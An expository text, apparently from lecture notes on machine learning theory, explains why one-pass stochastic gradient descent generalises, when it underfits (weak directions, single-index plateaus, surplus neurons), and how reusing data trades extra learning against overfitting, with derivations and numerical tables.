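A finite dataset can supply fresh examples for only one pass. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) notes that if the data are independent draws, one pass in any order chosen without looking at them is equivalent to drawing new examples one by one. With a batch size of 256, a dataset of 581,012 examples provides enough fresh batches for 2,269 steps.

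### A bound without the number of parameters

The standard bound needs three assumptions besides fresh examples:

- The loss on each example is a convex function of $\theta$.
- No gradient is longer than $G$. (Such a loss is called Lipschitz.)
- The starting point $\theta_1$ is within a distance $B$ of the best parameters $\theta^*$.

Let $g_t$ be the gradient on example $t$. The proof follows the squared distance to $\theta^*$. Expanding one step, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta g_t$, gives

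$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2=\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-2\eta\,\langle g_t,\theta_t-\theta^*\rangle+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

Now take expectations. Because example $t$ is fresh, $\nabla R(\theta_t)$ can replace $g_t$ in the middle term. Convexity then gives

$$\langle\nabla R(\theta_t),\theta_t-\theta^*\rangle\ \ge\ R(\theta_t)-R(\theta^*),$$

and the last term is at most $\eta^2G^2$. Rearranging,

$$2\eta\,\mathbb E\big[R(\theta_t)-R(\theta^*)\big]\le\mathbb E\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-\mathbb E\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2+\eta^2G^2 .$$

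When we add this up over $t=1,\dots,n$, the distances cancel except for the first, which is at most $B^2$, and the last, which we can drop because it only helps. Divide by $2\eta n$. Since $R$ is convex, its value at the average iterate $\bar\theta$ is at most the average of its values, so

$$\mathbb E\,R(\bar\theta)-R(\theta^*)\le\frac{B^2}{2\eta n}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the error from starting away from the optimum, and the second is the error from noisy gradients. The step size $\eta=B/(G\sqrt n)$ balances them and gives a bound of $GB/\sqrt n$.

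For a linear model with absolute error $|y-\theta^\top x|$ and inputs of length at most 1, $G=1$. If the best weights are at a distance of 5 from the start, 10,000 examples guarantee an expected excess risk of at most 0.05 relative to those weights, however many weights the model has. The number of parameters can still matter indirectly. If each of $p$ input variables has size 1, the inputs have length $\sqrt p$, so $G=\sqrt p$ and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $p$.

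This argument covers only the predictor that SGD returns and, unlike uniform convergence, does not compare training error with test error. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) compares one-pass SGD with minimising the training error. For linear models with weights of bounded length, the bounds for the two are of the same order. But full-batch gradient descent needs about $n$ times as much computation as one pass, because it takes about $n$ steps to get close enough to the minimiser and each step uses all $n$ examples.

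### Which assumption fails for neural networks

Not all of these assumptions are necessary. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan, in *SGD* (2021), state the classical result for problems where the test error is convex, even if the loss on each example is not. They also assume that the test error is Lipschitz, the distance to the optimum is bounded and the gradients have bounded variance. The proof works even without convexity of the test error, as long as the inequality above holds at every point SGD visits.

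The unbiased-gradient argument still works for a neural network, but this inequality can fail. In the earlier example of fitting $ab=1$ with loss $(ab-1)^2$, the gradient is zero at $a=b=0$, so the left side of the inequality is 0 while the right side is 1. SGD started there never moves, however many fresh examples it gets. More typically, a network can stay on a plateau for most of its single pass or learn some directions very slowly. It then underfits, which the $1/\sqrt n$ bound does not rule out for non-convex models.

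### The cost of gradient noise

One part of the argument does carry over to networks. Suppose the slope of the test error changes at a rate of at most $L$ per unit of distance. A single step on a fresh example then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\theta_{t+1})\,\big|\,\theta_t\big]\le R(\theta_t)-\eta\|\nabla R(\theta_t)\|^2+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[\|g_t\|^2\,\big|\,\theta_t\big].$$

With a small enough step size, one-pass SGD reduces test error on average unless the gradient of the test error is already close to zero. It does not overfit in the sense that it has no systematic tendency to fit the quirks of the examples it has seen.

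The last term means that test error can still rise during a single pass. In the example with $z=\pm1$, suppose $\theta$ starts at its best value, 0, and the step size is 0.1. Random variation in the examples moves $\theta$ away from 0, and the variance of $\theta$ grows until it settles at $0.1/1.9\approx0.053$. The noise in the last few dozen examples keeps $\theta$ away from 0, so the final predictor depends on the particular sample. Using a smaller step size or averaging $\theta$ reduces the effect. The average of $\theta$ over 10,000 steps has a variance of about 0.0001.

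### Constant steps in overparameterised linear regression

The $1/\sqrt n$ bound covers the worst case and ignores the structure of the data. For linear regression with squared loss, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, derived a much more detailed bound on the average iterate of one-pass SGD with a constant step size. As before, let $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs' principal directions, $\beta_i$ the true coefficients and $s^2$ the noise variance. Let $k$ be the number of directions with variance of at least $1/(\eta n)$. Starting from zero, the excess risk is at most of order

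$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\eta^2n^2}\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\beta_i^2}{v_i}+\sum_{i>k}v_i\beta_i^2}_{\text{signal not yet learned}}\;+\;\underbrace{s^2\Big(\frac kn+\eta^2n\sum_{i>k}v_i^2\Big)}_{\text{noise}} .$$

The theorem has one further term, with the same bracket as the noise term but with signal in place of $s^2$. It arises because each step uses only one random input, so the steps would be noisy even if the labels were not. The step size must be below a fixed fraction of $1/\sum_iv_i$. For Gaussian inputs that fraction is one third.

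The threshold $1/(\eta n)$ separates the directions that SGD has time to learn from those it does not. In a direction with variance $v$, $n$ steps take the coefficient a fraction of about $1-(1-\eta v)^n$ of the way to the value that fits the data. Noise gets in to the same extent, and costs at most about

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1-(1-\eta v)^n\big)^2$$

per direction. If $v$ is well above $1/(\eta n)$, the fraction is close to 1 and the cost is $s^2/n$, as in ordinary least squares with one coefficient. Below the threshold, the fraction is about $\eta nv$, so the cost is about $s^2\eta^2nv^2$. Adding up the two groups gives the noise term. There can be infinitely many weak directions, as long as their squared variances have a small enough sum.

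This makes a large difference when variances follow a power law, where the minimum-norm interpolator overfits in a tempered way. Under the approximation that Mallinar and colleagues used, that interpolator's excess risk from noise is about $s^2$ for $v_i=i^{-2}$, however much data there is. The table shows the noise term for one-pass SGD with $\eta=0.1$, with constants omitted.

| Examples $n$ | Directions above the threshold | Noise term |
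|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | $0.038s^2$ |
| 10,000 | 31 | $0.0042s^2$ |
| 1,000,000 | 316 | $0.00042s^2$ |

If the true weight vector has bounded length, the whole excess risk falls at the same rate, $n^{-1/2}$. Zou and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form for Gaussian inputs, so the formula captures how the risk depends on the data. Its constants are loose, because the upper and lower bounds on the noise term differ by a factor of more than 100.

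Fitting every label exactly can work better than one-pass SGD. In the earlier example with 10 strong directions, a million very weak ones and 1,000 examples, the exact fit added only $0.001s^2$ of extra noise. One-pass SGD with $\eta=0.01$ avoids almost all of that noise, but it loses signal of order $0.01\|\beta\|^2$, compared with $10^{-6}\|\beta\|^2$ for the exact fit. Most of this loss comes from including the early iterates in the average, when the model had learned little. Zou and colleagues show that averaging only the later iterates gives a better bound.

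Their simulations also show that using a single pass does not always prevent overfitting. With 2,000 dimensions and a noise variance of 1, one-pass SGD reached a training error below the noise variance for some choices of the $v_i$, which means it had partly fitted the noise. It still predicted well for one of these choices, but badly for another. How much noise a single pass fits depends on the data and the step size.

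### Near-optimal predictions with a poor training fit

Koren and colleagues proved that benign underfitting can occur by constructing a convex problem in which gradients have length at most 4 and parameters lie in a ball of radius 1. On this problem, SGD with a step size of order $1/\sqrt n$ has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, but its training error exceeds the lowest achievable training error by an amount that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

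In the construction, each example is a long list of bits, and each bit is 1 with a small probability. The main part of the loss is the length of the weight vector, computed using only the coordinates where the example has a 1. A new example has so few 1s that its loss is close to zero for almost any weights.

The list is so long that, at every step $t$, some position happens to hold a 1 in every example used so far. A second part of the loss records these positions in extra coordinates of the parameter vector, and its gradient makes SGD change the weight at one of them by $\eta$. This raises the loss on every earlier example. Later examples almost certainly have a 0 there, so no later gradient undoes the change.

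Suppose $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$. By the end, SGD has changed about 10,000 weights by 0.01 each. The first example has a 1 at nearly all of these positions, so its loss is about $0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=1$. The 5,000th example has a 1 only at the positions chosen after it, so its loss is about 0.7. The average loss over the training set is about 0.67, although all-zero weights would give almost zero. The weights SGD produces have almost zero loss on a new example.

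Many explanations of generalisation bound test error by training error plus the size of the gap between them, then show that both are small. Here neither is small, so these explanations cannot account for why SGD predicts well. This rules out uniform convergence, even over a set of predictors chosen after seeing the data, and algorithmic stability, the idea that a method generalises because changing one training example barely changes its output. SGD also cannot be minimising training error plus some reasonable penalty, since it doesn't come close to minimising training error. The proof of the $1/\sqrt n$ bound still works because it doesn't use training error.

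Kale and colleagues give a different argument against the penalty explanation. For any penalty fixed in advance, they construct a problem on which one-pass SGD achieves the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Minimising training error plus that penalty leaves a constant excess risk on the same problem, even if one tunes the penalty's strength to the data. The problem is convex only on average, because on 40% of examples the loss falls as the weights move away from the best ones. With enough coordinates, one of them happens to matter in exactly those training examples, so a large weight on that coordinate lowers the training error but ruins the predictions.

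If every individual loss is convex, the expected test error of one-pass SGD with the standard step size exceeds its expected training error by at most order $1/\sqrt n$. This follows because Koren and colleagues proved that the best fit to the training set beats $\theta^*$ on that set by at most that order on average. If the losses are convex only on average, the training error can be lower than the test error by a constant, even though SGD uses each sample only once.

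Benign underfitting also depends on the sampling scheme. Koren and colleagues showed that, for $n$ steps of SGD with replacement, a suitable average of the iterates has near-optimal test and training error. SGD can therefore reuse some examples and still achieve the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. At step $t$, the chance of drawing a previously used example is at most $(t-1)/n$, so nearly all the early steps use fresh examples, and the average gives those steps more weight.

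The original construction needs at least $2^{4n\log n}$ dimensions, which is more than $10^{27}$ for ten examples. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) reduces this to the order of $n^2$. For 10,000 examples, under 300 million dimensions are enough, which is well within the size of modern networks. The paper also replaces the original loss, which has corners where SGD can choose among several gradients, with a differentiable one. It also constructs a problem, in a similar number of dimensions, on which full-batch gradient descent overfits instead. With constant probability, gradient descent nearly minimises the training error but keeps a constant excess risk.

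The loss in both versions is still highly artificial, because it has to store the training examples in the parameters and use them to steer later steps. These results therefore refute general explanations of why SGD works, but they do not suggest that ordinary networks underfit in this way.

### One example and one large step

Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, found a much simpler case in which a model predicts well but fits its training data poorly. The case is ordinary linear regression with no label noise. One input direction, the spike, has $\gamma$ times the variance of each of $d$ nuisance directions. The label is the spike coordinate, rescaled to have variance 1. The learner does not know which direction is the spike.

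Take $\gamma=100$ and $d=1000$, with a single training example whose label is 1. Its spike coordinate is 10 and its nuisance part has a squared length of 1,000, so the whole input has a squared length of 1,100. One SGD step from zero, on half the squared error, gives the weights $\eta x$. The errors are

$$\text{training: }(1100\,\eta-1)^2,\qquad \text{test: }(100\,\eta-1)^2+1000\,\eta^2 .$$

The first part of the test error comes from getting the spike's coefficient wrong, and the second from the nuisance directions of new inputs.

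| Weights | Prediction on the training example | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact fit, $\eta=1/1100$ | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Best single step, $\eta=1/110$ | 10 | 81 | 0.09 |
| The same step taken twice on this example | −80 | 6,561 | 74 |

The exact fit predicts badly because it uses the nuisance directions to fit most of the label. The spike accounts for 100 of the 1,100 units of squared length, so its coefficient is only 1/11 of the right value. The minimum-norm interpolator loses signal in the same way when the weak directions have a large total variance. A step ten times larger brings the spike's coefficient to 91% of the right value. It also makes the nuisance weights ten times larger, but a new input's nuisance part points in a random direction and has little overlap with them. The training input's own nuisance part aligns with them exactly, so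 its prediction overshoots to 10.

Ranade and Sahai call this benign misfitting. It depends on using the example only once, as the last row of the table shows. At this step size, each further step on the same example multiplies its error by −9. Fresh examples avoid this problem because their nuisance parts barely overlap with those already in the weights.

A better linear predictor could not generally avoid the misfit. The training input is the sum of a spike part and a nuisance part at right angles to it, and the learner receives only the sum. Reflecting the true spike direction across the line through the training input gives a second direction that is equally consistent with the example. Weights off that line that favour one of the two directions do worse, on average over both, than weights on the line.

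### From one example to many

Ranade and Sahai assume that the nuisance parts of the $n$ training examples are all at right angles to one another and equally long. They consider predictors that are weighted sums of the training inputs, which include every predictor that gradient descent can reach from zero. The best of these begins to predict well once $n$ is well above $d/\gamma^2$, while the minimum-norm exact fit does so only once $n$ is well above $d/\gamma$. For $\gamma=100$ and $d=50{,}000$, these thresholds are 5 and 500 examples, though the transitions are gradual. With 500 examples the exact fit has a test error of 0.25, which the best predictor reaches with about 15.

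Between the thresholds, good predictions require a bad training fit. The table applies their formulas to 100 examples.

| Predictor | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum-norm exact fit | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best weighted sum of training inputs | 22.2 | 0.048 |
| One-pass SGD, $\eta=0.0002$ | 23.7 | 0.067 |
| One-pass SGD, $\eta=0.00001$ | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The larger step size is about five times the limit for repeated use of the same example, and the smaller one is within that limit. If a practitioner tuned the step size for stable training over many epochs, the model would therefore learn very little in the first epoch. The usual training curve records the loss on each example just before SGD uses it, and with the larger step size this loss falls steadily from 1 to about 0.02. The high training error shows up only if one evaluates the final model on the examples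 it has already used.

This differs from benign underfitting, where a predictor with low error on both the training and test sets exists and SGD with replacement finds one. In Ranade and Sahai's model, when $n$ is between the two thresholds, every weighted sum of the training inputs that has a small test error has a large training error. The misfit comes from the geometry of the data and does not require an unusual loss function.

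The model simplifies in several ways. The training inputs are fixed and all have the same spike coordinate, so they are not drawn from the test distribution, and the unbiased-gradient argument does not strictly apply. The nuisance parts are exactly perpendicular, which limits $n$ to at most $d$. Ranade and Sahai report that the two thresholds and the misfit persist in a companion paper where training and test inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution. The step size has to suit the problem, although a wide range works when the thresholds are far apart. The result concerns linear predictors and may not extend to neural networks, because Ranade and Sahai show that a nonlinear rule combining several linear predictors can predict well without the large training error.

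## Why one pass can leave a model underfitted

One-pass SGD takes at most one step per example, whereas full-batch gradient descent could take a million steps on 10,000 examples. A model that learns slowly therefore ends its single pass with a high test error, even if it can represent the true function and the examples are enough to identify that function.

### Weak directions need more steps

In linear regression, $n$ steps of one-pass SGD with step size $\eta$ multiply the average error in a direction's coefficient by about $(1-\eta v)^n$, where $v$ is the direction's variance. SGD therefore learns most of the coefficient if $v$ exceeds $1/(\eta n)$, the threshold in the bound of Zou and colleagues.

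If the variances are $v_i=1/i^2$ and the step size is 0.25, direction $i$ passes the threshold when $i$ is below $\sqrt n/2$. One pass therefore learns about 50 directions from 10,000 examples and about 500 from a million. After 10,000 examples, SGD has learned almost all of the coefficient of direction 10, 63% of the coefficient of direction 50, and 1% of the coefficient of direction 500.

The 10,000 examples are enough to fit more directions than this. By the exact formula for least squares, fitting the 500 strongest directions to them would add only about $0.05s^2$ to the excess risk, where $s^2$ now includes the variance of the other directions' contribution. Larger steps would not let SGD cover all 500 directions in one pass. With Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error of SGD grows without limit once the step size exceeds about 0.61, and even at that value 10,000 examples would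 cover only 78 directions. Batches of 100 at the original step size would leave only 100 steps, enough to cover 5 directions.

How much this raises test error depends on where the signal lies. The table shows the share of the squared signal that SGD has not learned, for three choices of the true coefficients $\beta_i$. These shares are for the average path of SGD and leave out the noise.

| Squared coefficients $\beta_i^2$ | After 10,000 examples | After 1,000,000 examples |
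|---|---|---|
| $1/i^2$ | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| $\sqrt i$ | 8.3% | 2.6% |

In the last row, 100 times as much data reduces the missing signal only about threefold. *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) defines hard problems by how fast the variances fall and how complex the best predictor is. It proves that several passes are statistically optimal on such problems and that a single pass is not.

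Very wide networks can behave in the same way. Xu and Zhu (2021), in *One-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied a ReLU network with fixed output weights, wide enough to train lazily, so that learning follows the directions of the neural tangent kernel. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the true function and the network after $t$ steps, and $\|\Delta_t\|$ its root mean square over new inputs. For every $\ell$, their bound has the form

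$$\mathbb E\|\Delta_t\|\le\prod_{j<t}(1-\eta_j\lambda_\ell)\,\|\Delta_0\|+\mathcal R_\ell+\text{noise},$$

where $\lambda_\ell$ is the strength of the kernel's $\ell$-th direction and $\mathcal R_\ell$ is the part of the initial error in weaker directions. Counting more directions as learnable shrinks $\mathcal R_\ell$, but the product then falls more slowly because $\lambda_\ell$ is smaller.

This bound applies to test error and shows which directions the network learns first, but it is far too loose to predict how many examples a network needs. The proof requires step sizes that decay as $\theta/(t+1)$, with $\theta$ small enough to control the noise term. For a noiseless polynomial target, the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in error only after at least $60^{120}$ steps, because no $\lambda_\ell$ can exceed 1/2.

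Some theories of how test error falls as models and datasets grow use the same picture. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) assumes that variances follow a power law, so the data have many progressively weaker directions and no sharp cutoff. With more examples, the model can then always learn a few more directions. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews a similar derivation by Lin and colleagues, in which test error depends on both the number of examples and the number of features the model keeps. In classification, rare classes can act like weak directions. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) found that when class frequencies follow a power law, the model learns the frequent classes first.

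### The flat start of a single-index model

The error along a weak direction starts falling at the first step, but in a nonlinear model, test error can stay almost constant for most of the pass and then fall quickly.

*Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses this for several problems, including the single-index model $y=\varphi(u^\top x)+\varepsilon$, with standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions and a unit vector $u$. The fitted model is $\varphi(w^\top x)$, with the same $\varphi$, and $w$ is rescaled to length 1 after every step. The model has only $d$ weights and can represent the target exactly.

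To compute the test error, write $\varphi$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, $\varphi=\sum_j c_jh_j$. These are polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. Up to scaling, the first few are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. If $q=u^\top w$ is the overlap between the learned and true directions, the test error is

$$R=s^2+2\sum_{j\ge1}c_j^2\,(1-q^j).$$

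The information exponent $k$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ with $c_j\ne0$. Near $q=0$, the slope of the test error is proportional to $q^{k-1}$. A random direction in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to $u$, with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$. If $k$ is 1, this small overlap does not reduce the slope at the start. If $k$ is 3 and $d$ is 1,000, the slope is about a thousand times smaller at the start than near the solution.

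The number of examples needed follows from the balance between this small slope and the noise in each gradient:

1. On average, a step of size $\eta$ raises the overlap by about $\eta q^{k-1}$.
2. A single-example gradient has length of order $\sqrt d$, and almost all of it is at right angles to $u$. Rescaling $w$ afterwards therefore lowers the overlap by about $\eta^2dq$.
3. The gain exceeds the loss only if $\eta$ is below about $q^{k-2}/d$. At the starting overlap, this is $d^{-k/2}$ for $k\ge2$. For $k=1$ the overlap soon grows, and a step size of order $1/d$ works.
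4. With $k\ge3$, growth at rate $\eta q^{k-1}$ from $q=1/\sqrt d$ takes about $d^{(k-2)/2}/\eta$ steps to reach a sizeable overlap. At the largest allowed $\eta$, that is $d^{k-1}$ steps. With $k=2$, growth is exponential and takes about $d\log d$ steps.

The table omits constants. Its third column gives the share of the avoidable error that the starting overlap removes.

| Target $\varphi(z)$ | $k$ | Removed at the start, $d=1{,}000$ | Examples needed | With $d=1{,}000$ |
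|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1 | 3% | $d$ | 1,000 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | 0.1% | $d\log d$ | 6,900 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 0.003% | $d^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | 0.0001% | $d^3$ | 1,000,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one-pass SGD succeeds with more examples than this, by a factor of up to about $(\log d)^2$. They also proved that with far fewer examples, the overlap stays near zero throughout the pass for a wide range of step sizes. Both results are about recovering $u$, and therefore about test error.

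A small change in the target can raise its exponent substantially. For example, $z^3$ has exponent 1 because it correlates with $z$, but subtracting $3z$ removes that correlation and raises the exponent to 3. Common activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid have exponent 1, and $|z|$ has exponent 2.

Once the overlap is sizeable, SGD can finish learning with a number of examples proportional to $d$, whatever the exponent $k$. If $k$ is at least 2, it therefore uses almost all its data to leave the starting region. In simulations with $d=3{,}000$, SGD used 90 million examples to learn $z^3-3z$ from random starts, but 1.5 million were enough from an initial overlap of 0.5. A run that ends on the plateau has a loss curve much like that of a model that cannot represent the target, though more data would have produced a sudden improvement.

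More data does not help if the learner's activation function is wrong in certain ways. If the labels follow $z^2-1$ and the learner fits a linear function of length 1, the test error is the same in every direction, so SGD moves randomly and learns nothing. If the leading Hermite coefficients of the label function and the learner's activation have opposite signs, zero overlap can be a local minimum.

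### What shortens the plateau, and what does not

Making the network wider does not by itself remove the plateau. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved, without the rescaling that Ben Arous and colleagues used, a lower bound of about $d^{k-1}$ examples for $k\ge2$ and about $d$ for $k=1$. The bound applies to two-layer networks whose width can grow as any fixed power of $d$, trained with the correlation loss, $-y f(x)$, which rewards predictions that agree with the labels.

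They compare training to a random walk. Every update to a hidden unit's weights is a multiple of the current input. If those multiples did not depend on the inputs, the weights would drift in a uniformly random direction, and their overlap with $u$ would stay around $1/\sqrt d$. They prove that actual SGD stays close to this behaviour while the true gradient is small compared with the noise.

The information exponent does not capture every such difficulty. For the target $\sin(u^\top x)$ with $u$ of length $\sqrt d$, the exponent is 1, but the gradient is exponentially small in $d$. Barzilai and Shamir proved that, for large enough $d$, the test loss stays almost unchanged for at least $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps. With a million dimensions, that is more than $10^{43}$ steps. The result holds even if each of the network's units is a sine function of the same form as the target.

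Changing the update rule can help much more. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) studied a method that uses each example once. It first adjusts the output weight with learning rate $\eta$, then uses the adjusted weight to update the hidden unit. The second update contains a term with $y^2$ as well as the usual term with $y$.

That extra term matters for a target such as $z^3-3z$. When $|u^\top x|$ is large, the label is as likely to be positive as negative, and its correlations with $z$ and $z^2$ are both zero. But $|u^\top x|$ tends to be large when the label is large in either direction, so the squared label has information exponent 2. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve.

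The $y^2$ term reduces the number of examples needed only when the learning rate for the output weight, $\eta$, is above about $1/\sqrt d$. At lower rates, the term is too small to matter and the method needs about $d^2$ examples, as ordinary one-pass SGD does. At higher rates, the number falls as $d/\eta^2$. For $d=1{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this means a million examples at $\eta=0.03$, 100,000 at $\eta=0.1$ and 1,000 at $\eta=1$. Tsiolis and colleagues found the predicted transition in a simulation with 50 dimensions. Ordinary one-pass SGD has no such transition because its update contains no $y^2$ term at any learning rate. Reusing examples can also lower the number needed, for instance by introducing a similar term.

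All these counts assume inputs that vary equally in every direction. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026), the task is to tell structured inputs from noise. With equal variance in every direction, one-pass SGD should need a number of examples that grows as the cube of the dimension. If the input variances follow a power law, as they do in natural images, and the signal lies along a high-variance direction, the number grows almost linearly with the dimension. The plateau on real data can therefore be shorter or longer than the one for equal-variance inputs, depending on whether the signal lies in a high-variance direction.

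### Surplus neurons can slow the end of training

Extra parameters can slow learning even when the data are unlimited and the target is simple. In *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, Xu and Du (2023) trained a sum of $m$ ReLU units to match a single ReLU unit, $\max(v^\top x,0)$, with Gaussian inputs and no label noise. They ran gradient descent on the test error itself, which is equivalent to using infinitely many examples at every step. The model is therefore overparameterised in the sense that it has more neurons than the target requires, rather than more parameters than examples.

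The test error falls exponentially with time $t$ when $m=1$, but only as $1/t^3$ when $m\ge2$ and training starts from small random weights. Xu and Du proved upper and lower bounds of order $1/t^3$ for the $m\ge2$ case.

The case of two units shows why. Let $v$ and $z$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the units have weights $\tfrac12v+az$ and $\tfrac12v-az$. Where both units are active, the $az$ terms cancel and the sum is exactly right. The prediction is wrong only for inputs in a thin wedge where one unit is active and the other is not.

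The probability of landing in that wedge is proportional to $a$, and the squared error there is proportional to $a^2$. The test error is therefore proportional to $a^3$, and its gradient to $a^2$. For small $a$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\frac2\pi a^2,$$

so $a$ falls as $1/t$ and the test error as $1/t^3$. A single unit that leans by $a$ has no partner to cancel its error. Its test error is about $a^2/4$, and $a$ shrinks exponentially.

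| Time | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.00042 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | $10^{-46}$ | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | Effectively 0 | $1.6\times10^{-9}$ |

Both columns start with $a=0.1$ and show half the squared error on new inputs. Two units have lower error at the start because their errors partly cancel, but this cancellation also makes them slower later. If all the units start out identical, or all point along $v$, the error again falls exponentially, but random starting weights avoid such cases with probability 1.

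The theorem does not cover SGD, but with small enough steps and fresh examples, one-pass SGD follows the same path on average, so its progress should also be slow in the slow direction. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (Richert, Worschech and Rosenow, 2021) reports a similar slowdown in one-pass SGD, using numerical solutions and an expansion near the solution. The target has two smooth hidden units and the model has up to several times as many, all with fixed output weights. Test error falls exponentially when the model also has two units, but only as $1/t^2$ when it has more.

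The rate differs from $1/t^3$ because the units are smooth. When two units copy the same target unit with opposite errors of size $a$, their combined output is wrong by about $a^2$. Test error is then of order $a^4$ and its gradient is of order $a^3$, so $a$ falls as $1/\sqrt t$ and test error falls as $1/t^2$.

Richert and colleagues also found that, without label noise, training reaches a plateau before the units start to specialise. The plateau's height does not depend on the model's width, but its length grows in proportion to width because they divide the output by the number of units. Raising the learning rate in proportion to width removes that effect. When they added noise to the labels and kept the learning rate constant, final test error fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

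A $1/t^3$ rate is slow only compared with an exponential one. Label noise usually keeps excess risk from falling faster than about $1/n$, and with a constant step size $t$ is proportional to $n$, so $1/t^3$ falls faster than that limit. The slowdown matters most when labels are almost noiseless, the required accuracy is very high, or the step size shrinks quickly. Constant steps become too short to make progress as the gradient flattens, but *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (2024) shows that suitable longer steps restore nearly exponential convergence in the single-neuron problem.

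### When extra parameters speed up training

Surplus neurons can prevent a more serious failure, in which a model never learns part of the target. In *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024), the target depends on several perpendicular directions. Each neuron trains independently and ends up aligned with the direction it overlapped with most at the start.

With 100 directions and 100 neurons, random assignment would leave about 37 directions without a neuron. With 460 neurons, the expected number is about one, and with 1,000 it is below 0.01. It is enough for the ratio of neurons to directions to grow as the logarithm of the number of directions. This result is about test error, since the neurons follow the gradient averaged over all possible inputs.

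Extra layers can speed up training even when they don't let the model represent any new functions. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) compares linear regression under a fourth-power loss with the same regression written as a product of two or three linear layers. The loss is so steep at first that ordinary gradient descent needs small steps to avoid diverging, and those steps are too small once the loss flattens. In some cases the layered version reaches a low loss much sooner, even though its optimisation problem is not convex. This comparison covers only the training loss, and reducing that faster need not improve predictions. *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) found a similar speed-up when a linear denoising model used two layers instead of one.

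The most general benefit is being able to fit every example exactly. In the earlier example with labels $z=\pm1$, no value of $\theta$ fits both labels, so SGD with a constant step keeps fluctuating around the best value. If every label were +1, each step of size 0.1 would shrink the error by 10%, leaving about 0.003% of the initial error after 100 steps. The noise disappears because every example's gradient is zero at the same solution.

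*Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* (Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt, 2019) gives general convergence rates for SGD when the model can fit the data exactly. For smooth convex losses, the average squared length of a single-example gradient is then at most a constant times the remaining loss. Gradient noise therefore fades as training progresses, so the step size need not shrink. After $t$ steps, the remaining loss is of order $1/t$, compared with the usual $1/\sqrt t$ for SGD on convex problems. If the loss also curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the squared distance to the solution falls exponentially. Full gradient descent has the same rates up to a constant factor, but requires computing the gradient of every example at each step.

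For a finite dataset, these rates concern training error and apply when SGD draws examples from it repeatedly. An overparameterised model can meet the exact-fit condition even when the labels are noisy, and SGD may then converge quickly to a predictor that fits the noise.

The same argument applies to test error in a single pass only if some setting of the parameters predicts every possible example perfectly. That requires noiseless labels and a model that can represent the true function, and extra parameters help only with the second requirement. Weak directions also remain a problem. With 1,000 directions and variances $1/i^2$, the exponential bound is multiplied by 0.999999 per example at best, so it takes millions of examples to become small.

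Vaswani and colleagues proved that, for non-convex models, SGD finds a point with a small gradient as efficiently as full gradient descent does if the gradient noise meets a stronger condition. The model at that point may still predict poorly, because the gradient is also small on the plateau of a single-index model.

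## What reusing the data gains and when it overfits

When one pass leaves a model underfitted and no new examples are available, training can continue on the old ones. The extra steps let SGD learn weaker directions or leave a plateau, but they can also make the model fit noise in the examples. If the model is overparameterised, enough epochs usually lead to an exact fit, so multi-pass training covers the range from the one-pass predictor to an interpolating one.

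### Gradient descent plus a fluctuation term

Suppose SGD draws each example at random from the training set, with replacement. Its average step from any given weights is then the full-batch step. In linear regression the gradient is a linear function of the weights, so the average of the SGD weights $w_t$ over all random draws equals $\hat w_t$, the weights of full-batch gradient descent after the same number of steps. Excess risk is quadratic in the weights, and the mean of a quadratic is its value at the mean plus a variance. With $v_i$ again the variance of direction $i$,

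$$\mathbb E\big[\text{excess risk of }w_t\big]=\text{excess risk of }\hat w_t+\sum_i v_i\,\mathbb E\big(w_{t,i}-\hat w_{t,i}\big)^2 .$$

Zou, Wu and colleagues call the last term the fluctuation error in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*. It is never negative, so SGD cannot do better on average than gradient descent with the same step size and number of steps.

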